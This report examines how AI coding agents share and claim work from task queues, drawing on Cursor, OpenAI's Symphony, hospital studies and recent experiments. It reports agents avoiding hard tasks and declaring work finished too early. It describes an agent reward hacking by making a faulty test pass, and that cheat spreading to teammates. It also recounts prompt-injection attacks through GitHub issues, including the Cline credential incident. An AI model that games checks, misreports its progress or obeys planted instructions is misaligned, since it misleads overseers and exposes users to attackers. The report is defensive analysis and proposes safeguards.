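Cursor's first design gives some evidence of what agents do when they can choose their work. Lin reports that, without a hierarchy, the agents became "risk-averse", avoiding difficult tasks and making small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for a hard problem or for a whole feature, and work continued for long periods without progress. The behaviour persisted after Cursor replaced the lock, so waiting for the lock cannot fully explain it.

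The account does not report how many easy and hard tasks the agents took. The switch to planners and workers changed several things at once, so its success does not show what assignment alone would have achieved. The choice of model probably matters too. Lin found that Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts, while GPT-5.2 stayed focused better over long periods. A different model might also choose different tasks.

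Carlini's agents did not show the same avoidance. When the Linux kernel was the large task that remained, all of them worked on it. Each failing test gave them a clear condition for success, which may have left less room for harmless changes that achieved little. The two accounts suggest that the form of the task list affects what agents pick, but neither team tested this.

When agents take the short tickets first, the number of closed tickets can overstate how much work is done. Suppose the shop has 90 tickets that need ten minutes each and ten that need three hours each. After the agents have closed the 90 short ones, the queue shows 90% of tickets finished, but they have done 15 hours of work and 30 hours remain. Someone tracking the age of the oldest open ticket would notice the problem much sooner than someone tracking only the number closed.

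### Radiologists who reorder their queues

Studies of people offer better measurements, because researchers have had large datasets and some natural experiments. *Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and colleagues, 2018) analysed 2.4 million diagnoses by radiologists, doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Software assigned cases at random to individual doctors' queues, and the doctors could then take cases out of order.

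Quartz's *Giving employees flexibility is all the rage*, which reports on an earlier version of the study, adds that the company had an implicit policy of taking cases in order. The doctors took cases out of order more than 42% of the time, favouring those similar to the one they had just read and those they expected to finish quickly. More experienced doctors departed from the order more often.

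A simple comparison of reading times could mislead, since a doctor may reorder because the next case looks slow. But cases were assigned randomly, so some queues happened to hold a quicker case, or one similar to the last, which gave the doctor more reason to depart from the order. The researchers used this variation to estimate the effect of reordering itself.

Reordering slowed the doctors down, with cases taking 13% longer when doctors made their own schedule, according to Quartz. One statistical model in the published study's *Online Appendix* allows for the type of case and the state of the queue. In that model, a doctor with no experience took about 8% longer to read a case taken out of order, and about 12% longer if the doctor had jumped to the case with the shortest expected time. Experience reduced this slowdown but did not eliminate it.

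Doctors also lost time when they grouped similar cases themselves, but saved time when similar cases happened to arrive together. Repetition seems to help, but arranging it takes more time than it saves. Ibanez suggested to Quartz that searching through the queue takes longer than people realise, although the study did not establish the cause. An agent similarly uses tokens to search its queue. If it reads 500 tickets of 200 tokens each before every choice, it takes in 100,000 tokens before it begins the work.

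*Task Selection and Workload* (2020) proposes that people choose easier tasks as their workload rises, and concludes in its subtitle that focusing on completing easy tasks hurts performance. Radiologists call selective choice cherry-picking. In Health Imaging's *How to prevent cherry picking on radiology worklists*, one radiologist blames it on the way practices count work. She says the usual billing units do not distinguish an easy case from a complex one. Her group uses software to estimate each case's complexity and credits doctors in minutes.

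### Physicians who divide patients among themselves

Chan (2016), in *Teamwork and Moral Hazard*, found that workers became faster when they took over a decision from the centre. He studied a large hospital emergency department with two treatment areas, called pods, where two physicians usually worked side by side. In one pod, the physicians had always divided arriving patients between themselves. In the other, a triage nurse assigned each patient to a physician until March 2010, when the physicians there also began dividing patients themselves.

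The 2014 draft, *Teamwork and Moral Hazard among Emergency Department Physicians*, covers 380,699 visits over six years. Chan compared the change in the second pod with the trend in the first. Most of the physicians worked in both pods, so he could also compare the same people under both systems. Pay and staffing rules stayed the same. Patients' stays became 11–15% (20 to 25 minutes) shorter under self-management.

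Nearly all of the gain came from ending what Chan calls foot-dragging. The nurse could see how many patients each physician had, but not how much work those patients still needed, so a physician who kept a patient longer than necessary looked busy and was less likely to get another. Under nurse assignment, stays lengthened by 0.6% for each additional patient who had arrived at the department in the preceding hour, even though the nurse had not yet sent those patients to either pod. This effect did not appear under self-management. Once Chan allowed for foot-dragging, the remaining difference between the systems was statistically insignificant.

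Having a colleague present also reduced foot-dragging. When a nurse assigned the patients, foot-dragging was about five times as strong if a physician had no colleague in the pod. Colleagues could see whether someone was really busy, and under self-management they could use that knowledge when they divided the patients.

Self-management could also have led each physician to wait for the other to take the next patient. Chan found no sign of longer delays before a physician's first order for a patient, and no significant change in deaths, hospital admissions or return visits. The evidence on deaths is imprecise, because his estimates exclude only a rise of 0.8 percentage points or more, which is large compared with the normal rate of 2%.

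### Why the two studies differ

The two studies concern different decisions. The physicians in Chan's study decided who would take a patient, and they had better information for that decision than the nurse did. The radiologists in Ibanez and colleagues' study already had their cases and decided only the order. A radiologist working alone at a screen had no colleague's workload to consider, so reordering brought little benefit to offset the time it took.

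The physicians also had much less freedom than agents that choose their own tasks. The nurse still decided which patients went to the pod and when, and one of the two physicians had to treat each of them. Song, Tucker and Murrell (2013), in *The Impact of Pooling on Throughput Time in Discretionary Work Settings*, found that emergency department stays were shorter when each physician had a dedicated queue than when physicians shared a pooled one. That fits Chan's explanation, since a physician with a fixed share of patients cannot pass work to a colleague by slowing down.

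Chan's gain may not carry over to software agents. Nobody has shown that coding agents prolong tasks to avoid new ones, and a harness can report whether an agent is running without asking the agent. The radiologists' behaviour looks closer to what Lin saw at Cursor, though a tired doctor and a language model may prefer easy tasks for different reasons. Neither hospital study shows what happens to work that everyone avoids, because somebody eventually had to see each patient and read each scan, whereas a hard ticket in an agent queue can stay open indefinitely.

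### Priority, ageing and restricted lists

The simplest remedy is to number each ticket by importance and have the queue list the most important first. This ranking decides what agents do if they take the next ticket in order. Agents that choose freely can ignore it unless the queue refuses claims that don't follow it. CamSaS notes that schedulers with no central control have difficulty enforcing strict priorities. A shared queue can enforce them more easily, as long as every claim passes through it.

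Strict priority can leave some tickets undone. Suppose a ticket to rewrite the shop's name check has priority 3. As long as new tickets with priority 6 arrive faster than the agents can finish them, no agent will start the rewrite. Ageing prevents this by raising a ticket's priority as it waits.

If every open ticket gains one point a day, the rewrite has 7 points after four days and outranks any new ticket with priority 6. Those newer tickets never catch up because they gain points at the same rate. A priority-6 ticket stays ahead of the rewrite only if it arrived less than three days after it, so a limited number of tickets can go first. The people in charge choose the rate of ageing. If it is too slow, old tickets wait for weeks, and if it is too fast, the queue comes close to first come, first served and urgent work loses its advantage.

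Ageing moves a neglected ticket to the top of the list, but an agent with free choice can still ignore it. Showing only a few tickets at a time limits this. If three are visible, agents can keep avoiding two hard ones as long as easier tickets keep filling the third place. Once all three are hard, the next agent has to take one. Showing only one ticket removes the choice and makes the system next-in-order pull.

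A compromise is to let agents choose freely until a ticket reaches a set age, then make it the only ticket the next suitable agent can claim. This ensures that an agent claims the ticket, but the agent may make a small, safe change and report the job done, so the centre still needs to test the result. If several agents fail in turn, the queue should pass the ticket to a person and let other work continue. That person may find that the ticket needs splitting, as Carlini did with the kernel.

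The centre can also limit which agents see which tickets. Health Imaging's *Redefining PACS worklist priorities* describes radiology software that sorts each new scan into one or more queues by features such as scan type and whether the patient is in hospital. The shop could similarly keep payment tickets in a queue that only agents with the payment tests can read. This restores part of the dispatcher's power to match tasks with workers and shortens the list each agent has to read.

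Separate queues bring back some of the idleness that pull allocation was meant to remove. Three payment agents may have twenty tickets waiting while the other seventeen have nothing to do. The shop could give more agents the payment tests, or open routine payment tickets to all agents once they have waited an hour, but then it would again have less control over which agents change the checkout form.

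## Designs that put planners or a scheduler around the queue

An organization can put a scheduler or planners between the agents and the shared queue, so that the agents no longer choose their own work. OpenAI uses a conventional program that picks tickets by fixed rules. At Cursor, planner agents define the tasks and worker agents take them.

### OpenAI's Symphony

OpenAI published Symphony in April 2026 as a written specification with a sample implementation. It connects the company's coding agent, Codex, to the issue tracker Linear. In the specification, a single central program, the scheduler, selects tickets from the tracker, claims each one and starts an agent on it, although Kotliarskyi and colleagues write of letting agents "pull work from our task tracker".

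The scheduler repeats the same cycle every 30 seconds by default. It checks on the agents already at work, fetches the tickets in an active state, sorts them, and starts agents on the eligible ones until no slots remain. A ticket is eligible only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It has an identifier, a title and an active state, which by default means "Todo" or "In Progress".
- The scheduler has not already claimed it.
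- Fewer than ten agents are running, or fewer than whatever limit the team has set instead. A team can also set a separate limit for tickets in a particular state.
- If it is in "Todo", every ticket that it depends on has reached a final state such as "Done".

Tickets with the highest priority go first and, within one priority, the oldest. Tickets without a priority go last.

Suppose nine agents are busy at the shop and three tickets are waiting. The change to the newsletter form has priority 1 but depends on an unfinished repair to the name check. The O'Brien ticket has priority 2, and the spelling mistake on the help page has no priority. The scheduler skips the newsletter form, starts a tenth agent on the O'Brien ticket, and leaves the spelling mistake until a slot opens.

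Symphony's scheduler therefore decides which ticket each agent gets, when it starts and how many agents run, so the agents themselves do not pull work. The system as a whole does, because engineers only file tickets and the scheduler fetches the next one when it has room.

A dispatcher could do more than follow these simple rules. Every ticket gets a session of the same coding agent in its own folder, so the scheduler does not match tickets with suitable agents. It also follows strict priority and does not raise a ticket's priority as it waits, so the spelling mistake could wait indefinitely.

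The agent still makes one decision that affects the queue, since its updates to its own ticket largely determine when work on that ticket ends. The scheduler only reads the tracker, and the agent usually updates the ticket itself, for example by moving it to "Human Review" when it considers the work ready. If a session ends while the ticket is still active, the scheduler checks again about a second later and can start another session.

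A team can use the list of active states to approve work before it begins. The shop could make "Approved" the only state from which new work starts, and have an engineer move tickets there. An optional tool in the specification lets an agent send Linear any query or change using the team's access, so the shop would have to restrict that tool to keep agents from approving tickets themselves.

### More merged changes, less steering

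On some teams at OpenAI, the number of merged changes rose by 500% in the first three weeks. Kotliarskyi and colleagues don't give the starting numbers, the results for other teams or the number of defects. Merged changes also measure volume better than value, and one ticket can produce several. The engineers had previously handed out tasks themselves, so the increase is evidence about the effect of relieving them of that work, not about whether a scheduler chooses tasks better than agents would.

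When the engineers stopped directing sessions and began assigning whole tickets, they could no longer keep guiding and correcting an agent during a task. Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that agents sometimes produced work that missed the goal completely. The team responded by adding tests, tools and documentation so that later agents would do better. Engineers still work directly with an agent on ambiguous problems and tasks that need strong judgement.

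frantic.im's *Building Symphony*, written by the engineer who built Symphony, describes a substitute for steering. When an agent goes badly wrong, the engineer rewrites the ticket and moves it to a special "Rework" state, which tells the next agent to start from scratch and avoid the old approach. This corrects the task but discards the work already done, whereas an engineer watching a live session could have typed one sentence at the first wrong turn. Changing a ticket's state can also stop the agent working on it, but this is less precise than correcting the agent.

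The same post describes a stress test on a simple to-do application that had no special preparation for agents. One agent had a ticket to file feature requests in an endless loop, and Symphony started agents on them. The scheduler handled the load well, but the agents constantly broke each other's work, got stuck resolving conflicts and struggled to get the application running. Separate folders and a cap on the number of agents did not prevent this, because the agents' changes still had to fit together in one program.

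### Cursor's planners and workers

At Cursor, agents made the central decisions. After its agents of equal status failed to coordinate, the company tried several hierarchies. In one, a single lead agent, the executor, planned continuously and managed all the workers. Lin reports that it went to sleep at random, stopped running agents, did the work itself, created only a few narrow tasks, and declared the project finished too early. He attributes this to the number of jobs the executor had, including planning, research, reviewing code, merging changes, and judging whether the work was complete.

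The final design divides those jobs. A root planner is responsible for the user's whole request and creates tasks, but writes no code. If part of the request is large, it starts a subplanner for that part, and the subplanner can start others. Workers pick up the tasks, and each works in its own copy of the code. A worker doesn't communicate with any other agent until it finishes. It then writes one report, which the system sends to the planner that requested the task.

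The worker's report covers problems and departures from the plan as well as the finished work. In the shop, a worker that repairs the checkout form might report that the software for printing address labels also rejects apostrophes. The planner could then create a task to fix that software. This way, information reaches the planner without the worker having to understand the whole shop.

Lin does not say whether a worker may choose among several open tasks or receives the next one. In either case, the planner is not told which worker has its task, and this design, like Symphony, does not allow a worker to be redirected during a task. To find out which agent is doing what and why, a person has to combine records from planners and workers. This is possible because Cursor logged every agent message, action and command output with a timestamp.

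In a week-long run of 10 million tool calls, the system peaked at about 1,000 commits per hour (a commit is a saved set of code changes). Nobody had to intervene after the start.

### Why Cursor removed its integrator

An earlier version also had a central integrator agent, which checked the quality of all the workers' changes and merged them so that hundreds of workers would not try to merge at once. It soon became a bottleneck. If each commit took an integrator one minute, Cursor would have needed 17 integrators to handle 1,000 commits an hour, and would have had to coordinate their decisions. Cursor removed the role and let workers resolve their own conflicts, which, according to Lin, they could already do.

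The company also stopped requiring every commit to be fully correct. Under that rule, one small error, such as a typo, could halt the whole system because workers left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Without the rule, workers continued their own tasks and relied on other agents to fix errors soon. Lin describes the resulting error rate as small and constant but gives no figure.

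A constant rate is plausible for errors that other agents notice. Suppose 2% of 1,000 commits an hour introduce an error and agents take half an hour on average to fix one. The code will then contain about ten errors at any moment (20 an hour × half an hour), however long the project runs. But the number stays constant only if somebody finds the errors. If one commit in 1,000 removes a safeguard and no test fails, a day at the peak rate adds 24 such faults, and no agent has a reason to look for them. An agent that made the O'Brien error disappear by deleting the name check would introduce such a fault.

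By removing the integrator, Cursor therefore lost the only step that checked every change before other agents could build on it. Someone reading the shared code can no longer assume that any particular commit has passed review, and by the time anyone finds a fault, many later changes may rely on it. Lin's answer is a separate "green" branch, which an agent regularly copies from the main one and repairs before release. This can protect users if the final checks are good, but it does not stop other agents from working on faulty code in the meantime.

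The project was an experimental web browser that Cursor did not intend for outside use, so temporary errors did little harm. The shop could likewise let agents commit directly and leave errors for other agents to fix later in code that customers cannot reach, but not in a live checkout form.

### Experiments with central and peer groups

Accounts from OpenAI and Cursor cannot isolate the effect of central control, because each company changed many things at once. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) held more factors constant in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task set and form of organisation. They kept tools and instructions the same throughout and matched reasoning budgets on average.

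In the centralised groups, one agent divided a task among others and checked their results. In the decentralised groups, agents of equal status debated until they agreed. The table gives average success rates on five of the task sets.

| Task set | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
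| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

The type of task affected success far more than whether a group had a leader or worked as peers. Financial questions are easy to divide, because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order, and a group used much of its budget discussing steps that a single agent took without discussion. Across all six task sets, groups with a leader succeeded 46.3% of the time, groups of peers 47.7% and single agents 46.6%.

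Unlike agents that pick separate tasks from a shared queue, the decentralised agents in these groups worked together on one problem. The results are therefore more relevant to central checking than to central assignment.

Kim and colleagues also drew a rule of thumb from their results: extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested this rule in customer service. They compared a single agent with a centralised team of three in about 7,950 simulated conversations about flights, shopping and telephone faults. The team scored 28 percentage points lower on average. In the two cases where the rule clearly predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower.

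This was a hard test for the team, partly because Yang and Shi had the lead agent plan without seeing the definitions of the tools that its database agent used. Of the lead agent's orders to change data, the database agent carried out only 25% exactly as issued, and some orders named tools that did not exist. A correction raised the share to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment with it. The study also had no decentralised team. Its clearest lesson for a dispatcher is that an agent giving orders needs to know accurately what its workers can do.

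In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents 20 programming subtasks. They assigned the subtasks beforehand in one experiment and let the agents choose their own in the other. Distributed computing theory predicts that agents choosing their own tasks will send more messages and interfere with each other more often, while a team with fixed assignments will suffer more when one member is slow. The researchers found the same kinds of problems in teams of language models.

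They also tested Amdahl's law, a limit that applies to both. If a share p of the work can run in parallel, s agents can speed it up by a factor of at most 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). With p at 0.5, Symphony's ten agents could finish at most 1.8 times as fast as one, and no number of agents could double the speed. Raising the cap on agents therefore helps little when the tickets depend on each other.

Some of the same researchers later combined the two methods in a system called LATTE, which did well in their experiment (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026, *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*). LATTE is built around a shared map of tasks and their dependencies. Workers can claim any task whose prerequisites are finished, and can propose new ones. A lead agent can also assign tasks, take them back from stalled workers, close them, or order a check of a risky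 result. If two workers claim the same task, the system settles the conflict centrally.

In 300 trials with teams of five, LATTE reached an average accuracy of 80%, compared with 74% for decentralised teams and 70% for teams whose leader assigned everything. On average it used a little over half as many tokens as the next most economical design, in which the leader fixed all assignments at the start. The accuracy results are less decisive than the token savings, because all three kinds of team scored at least 93% on data analysis, with only small differences between them, and both LATTE and the decentralised teams scored 100% on debugging. The researchers also designed both the tasks and the system. Still, the trials show that workers can claim tasks for themselves while a centre keeps the power to take them back.

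*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) also found an advantage in letting agents make only some of the decisions. Across 25,000 tasks and groups of 4 to 256 agents, the best arrangement fixed the order in which agents acted but let each choose its own role. It scored 14% higher than central coordination and 44% higher than full autonomy. Weaker models did better with a rigid structure, so a team that changes its model may need to reconsider how much choice to give its agents. Choosing a role in a joint task also differs from choosing a ticket, so these results may not apply to shared queues.

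### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for groups whose agents worked separately with no checking, 7.8 for decentralised groups and 4.4 for centralised ones. The figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' records, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They do not measure wrong answers, so they do not show that a central checker almost halves the mistakes that peers make.

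Kim and colleagues also found that groups failed at the task itself only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Once they allowed for other features of coordination, such as efficiency, error amplification had no statistically significant effect on success. Having one agent check the others' results did modestly reduce some kinds of mistakes. For example, centralised groups left out needed information at a rate of 8.3%, against 11.2% in decentralised groups.

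A central agent can also spread errors of its own. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this much as epidemiologists model an infection. If s(t) lists how likely each agent is to hold a certain error in round t, then at first

s(t + 1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t)

Here β is the rate at which the error passes along a link between agents, δ is the rate at which agents drop it, A is the matrix showing which agents are linked, and I is the identity matrix. The error grows if βρ(A) is greater than δ, where ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of A and tends to rise with the number of links.

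ρ(A) is 4 for a hub linked to 16 workers and 16 for 17 agents that are all linked to each other. With equal rates, an error should therefore grow faster among the fully linked agents. In the experiments, however, errors spread rapidly through groups with a hub and accumulated more slowly in decentralised ones, so the number of links cannot fully explain how errors spread. Workers may accept an instruction from a hub more readily than a remark from a peer, which would raise β.

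These findings are consistent with those of Kim and colleagues if the effect of an error depends on where it starts. A hub can catch a worker's mistake before other agents rely on it, but the hub's own mistake goes out to every worker.

### When the central agent fails

An invented example shows how reliable a central agent has to be. Sixteen workers each have a 5% chance of getting their task wrong, so without a lead agent they get 0.8 tasks wrong on average. Adding a lead agent that catches three-quarters of these errors, but has a 5% chance of misunderstanding the project and spoiling all 16 tasks, raises the average to about 1. The lead agent lowers the average only if its own chance of failure is below about 3.8%. Even then, each of its failures spoils every task at once, whereas the workers' errors are spread out and easier to repair one by one.

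Workers can't easily notice such a failure. Reid and colleagues point out that they generally cannot see the whole task, so a poor division of the work affects everything that follows. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) analyzed failures in research, coding, web browsing and document search, and identified the central agent as the bottleneck. The failures usually occurred because that agent lost track of the overall plan, and seldom because of the workers' tools.

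Kim and colleagues have contrary evidence from web research. When they mixed stronger and weaker models, centralised groups with strong workers did better than those with a strong leader. The two results concern different tasks, and a weak leader may do little harm when it is obvious how to divide the work. A team deciding where to use its best model would have to test both arrangements on its own work.

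It also matters whether workers can report problems back to the planner. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jia and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into three kinds of agent group. Groups with feedback loops neutralised more than 40% of the faults that caused a one-way pipeline to fail. Cursor's worker reports provide such a loop, since a worker can tell its planner that the task rests on a mistake, but this helps only if the planner then changes its plan.

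Symphony's scheduler fails differently because it is a conventional program that does not interpret the project and so cannot misunderstand it. If it fails to fetch new tickets from the tracker, it starts no new agents in that cycle and lets the existing ones keep working. After a restart, it uses the tracker and the saved folders to determine what to do. Its weak point is the instruction file that a team writes for it, because every agent receives those instructions along with its ticket. If the shop's team wrote in the file that agents should close a ticket once the error message had gone, the scheduler would send that instruction to ten agents at a time.

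## What agents add to the queue and copy from its record

A team's instruction file is meant to guide every agent, but agents also influence one another through the queue, perhaps in ways nobody planned. A ticket written by one agent affects what another does next, and work in a shared record gives later agents an example to follow. Customers and the public can also influence the agents if the queue carries their text.

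### How follow-up tasks multiply

Symphony's agents often notice possible improvements outside their current ticket, such as speeding up slow code or organising a program better. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) report in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* that the agents then file a new ticket for the engineers to evaluate and schedule later, and that agents also pick up many of these follow-ups. An engineer can also ask for a plan for a large piece of work and, once the plan looks right, have an agent turn it into a tree of dependent tickets.

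Letting agents file tickets can make their extra work easier to review. Docs.rs' *opensymphony 1.3.3*, which documents an independent version of Symphony, includes an instruction file that tells agents to file a separate ticket instead of expanding the one they have. If agent 12 repaired the newsletter form while working on the O'Brien ticket, a reviewer of the checkout repair would have to notice an unrelated change. A separate ticket lets people judge the second repair on its own. Banning new tickets might therefore lead agents to do extra work where people are less likely to see it.

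Follow-up tickets can lead to follow-ups of their own. Let m be the average number of new tickets that an agent files while doing one task. A ticket written by a person, the seed, then leads to m tickets on average, which lead to m² more, and so on. If m is below 1, the average total, including the seed, is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

One seed leads on average to 5 tasks in all when m is 0.8, and to 20 when m is 0.95. When m is 1 or more, the average is infinite. The formula treats m as constant, but a real project may run out of things to fix, or each change may create more of them.

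An engineer who looks at only a few tickets can misjudge how much work agents create. Suppose 60% of tasks lead to no follow-ups and 40% lead to two, so that m is 0.8. Then 60% of seeds produce no further work, and each of the rest leads to 11 tasks on average, counting the seed. Someone who checked three or four recent tickets could find no follow-ups and conclude that agents hardly ever create work.

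A queue can also overload before m reaches 1. If people at the shop write 40 tickets a day and the agents can finish 250, the agents are fully occupied when 40 / (1 − m) = 250, or m = 0.84. Above that point the backlog grows every day, even though each seed still leads to a finite number of tasks. The engineer can estimate m by dividing the number of tickets agents filed in a week by the number they finished.

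### Approval, budgets and depth limits

The strictest control requires a person to approve each new ticket before agents can start work on it. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Open-Sources Symphony, a SPEC.md for Autonomous Coding Agent Orchestration* (2026), a human developer is responsible for reviewing agent-generated tickets before Symphony assigns them. The scheduler does not enforce this review. It starts work on any eligible ticket in an active state, whoever wrote it, so the review depends on agents filing their tickets in a state that isn't active.

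The instruction file on Docs.rs tells agents to file follow-ups in "Backlog", which the scheduler ignores, and leave them there until a person moves them to "Todo". As with the shop's "Approved" state, this works reliably only if the agents' tracker permissions stop them from putting an unapproved ticket into an active state.

Approval lowers m. If each finished task leads to 1.2 proposals and people approve half of them, m falls to 0.6 and each seed leads to 2.5 tasks. With 40 seeds a day, the agents finish 100 tasks and people have 120 proposals to read. Approving one plan for a whole tree of tickets takes less time than approving each ticket, but the approver has not seen the wording the agents will work from.

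A depth limit needs less human attention. The seed has a depth of 0, its follow-ups have a depth of 1, their follow-ups have a depth of 2, and so on. The queue rejects any ticket beyond the limit.

| New tasks per task (m) | Average total per seed without a limit | Average total with a depth limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.7 |
| 1.00 | No finite average | 4.0 |
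| 1.50 | No finite average | 8.1 |

A depth limit keeps the average finite even when m is above 1, but it doesn't stop one agent from filing hundreds of tickets at the same depth. In the stress test of Symphony, one agent filed feature requests in an endless loop. Every request came directly from the same ticket, so all of them would have had a depth of 1.

A budget covers that case. The queue could allow each seed 20 further tickets, or a fixed number of tokens, for all its descendants to share. Once they have used it up, any new proposal goes to a person. But agents may use it up on trivial improvements before one of them finds something serious, so the shop might exempt reports of security faults and send those straight to the engineer.

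Both limits depend on a reliable record of which ticket led to which. According to the file on Docs.rs, agents should link each follow-up to their current ticket. If an agent forgot the link, the follow-up would look like a new seed with a full budget. The harness tracks which ticket each agent holds, so it can add the link itself.

In Claude Code, a script called a TaskCreated hook can block a new task and send the agent feedback. The shop could use one to enforce a budget, reject duplicates, or require a description of how to tell when the task is done. Such a script is better at checking a task's form than its value, and an agent that learns why its pointless task was blocked may simply reword it. The hook is still useful because the shop can't always remove the tool that creates tasks. Anthropic states that in sessions with a shared task list, teammates that run inside the main terminal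 keep this tool even if the user's definition of their role forbids it.

### Hostile instructions in task text

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text, and it can mistake a sentence in the material for an instruction. An attack that exploits this is called prompt injection. Suppose the shop automatically turns customers' complaints into tickets. A complaint about the checkout form might include a sentence telling AI agents to reveal a password. The attacker can hide the sentence in text that a web page doesn't display but an agent reads, so the engineer sees only an ordinary complaint. The attacker doesn't need to know which agent will handle the ticket, since it stays in the queue until one claims it.

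Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, describes how such text endangered Cline, a company that makes a coding agent. In December 2025, Cline set up an agent based on Claude to sort the issues people posted on GitHub, where the company publishes its code. Any GitHub user could post an issue, and the agent could run commands on the machine it ran on, so an outsider could write an issue title that led the agent to run commands the outsider chose. The agent had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared temporary storage with the process that published new releases. An attacker could tamper with that storage to take over the release process and reach the publishing credentials.

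Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one active. On 17 February someone used the exposed credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which was available for about eight hours and installed another program, OpenClaw, on users' computers. The harm was small because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. Rizwan does not trace how this person obtained the credential, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* lists an attack through the issue-sorting agent as the reported route.

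Rizwan compares Cline's arrangement to "giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands. Cline decided that any future automation of this kind would be able to read but not run commands. Once hostile text has got through, the main protection is limiting what a misled agent can reach. The text can also remain after the task that brought it in has ended. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that, before the vendors issued fixes, an attacker could use one OpenAI issue-handling workflow to plant instructions that persisted between runs and steered a second agent.

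Attacks seem to be rare among the hidden messages that people leave for AI. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, a study by researchers from the security company Radware and the Technion, an Israeli university, identified 2,281 such messages in GitHub issues, proposed code changes and comments. Development teams wrote 67% of them to instruct their own agents or divide tasks among those agents. Only 43, or 2%, were attacks, most often attempts to steal credentials. HeadTopics summarises the study in *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」 小型AIの操作狙うものも……1億4500万件を調査*.

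The researchers then tried the 43 attacks on five models. Four never followed the hostile instructions, while OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna followed them in 8 cases. Teams tend to choose small, fast models like this one to process large numbers of issues, so the cheapest agent for reading outsiders' text may also be the easiest to mislead. The results for the other four are encouraging, but they cover only existing attacks, and a determined attacker could keep rewriting the text until a particular model followed it.

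### Recording who wrote each task

A filter that deleted all hidden text would remove about 35 legitimate notes for every attack in that collection. Information about who wrote a message is more useful to an agent's harness than information about whether the message is hidden.

The tracker should record which account wrote each title, description and comment, and the harness should pass this on to the agent. Recording only the ticket's author is not enough, because strangers may later comment on a ticket that an engineer opened. Under the instruction file on Docs.rs, agents must treat every request in the comments on their code, from a person or a bot, as blocking until they act on it or justify refusing it. If the public can comment, an agent that follows this rule without knowing who wrote each comment will give a stranger's request the same weight as a colleague's.

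The shop could also keep outsiders' tickets in a separate queue. Agents that read this queue would have no passwords and could not run commands, but they could still sort complaints, find duplicates and draft tickets for the main queue. A person would check each draft against the raw text of the complaint, including any hidden parts, before other agents could claim the ticket. Cline's settings had instead let its agent respond to users who had no permission to change the project.

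The record of authorship also has to follow the text from one ticket to the next. If agent 12 reads a customer's complaint and files a follow-up, the tracker will name agent 12 as the author, although the customer may have shaped the follow-up's wording. A cautious rule would give every follow-up the trust level of the least trusted text the agent read during the task. Because agents read widely, this would soon mark much of the queue as untrusted, and people would need to review tickets to restore their trust level. The rule would still miss customer text that an employee pastes into a ticket under her own name.

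### Cheating after a teammate's cheat

Agents can also pick up bad practices from each other when no one writes with hostile intent. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking is passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work properly. Vaid ran 17 experiments and preregistered each one, fixing the design and planned analysis in writing beforehand. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked. They used six commercial models, but about 80% of the agents ran gpt-5.6-luna.

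Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. In the shop, the equivalent would be a test that expects the checkout form to reject the name O'Brien. Agents had instructions not to change or bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could report the fault or submit a correct program that failed the test. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example with a program that returned the wrong answer for just that input.

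Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most experiments, the software labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the tests the agents could see and "rejected" if it did not, so it accepted the cheats and rejected the honest work.

Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and there was no earlier cheating to copy. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When agents working alone had that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

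Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In teams that produce their own records, a problem that tempts one agent may also tempt its teammates, which would widen this gap. Vaid avoided this effect in another experiment by controlling how many accepted cheats the record contained.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
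|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

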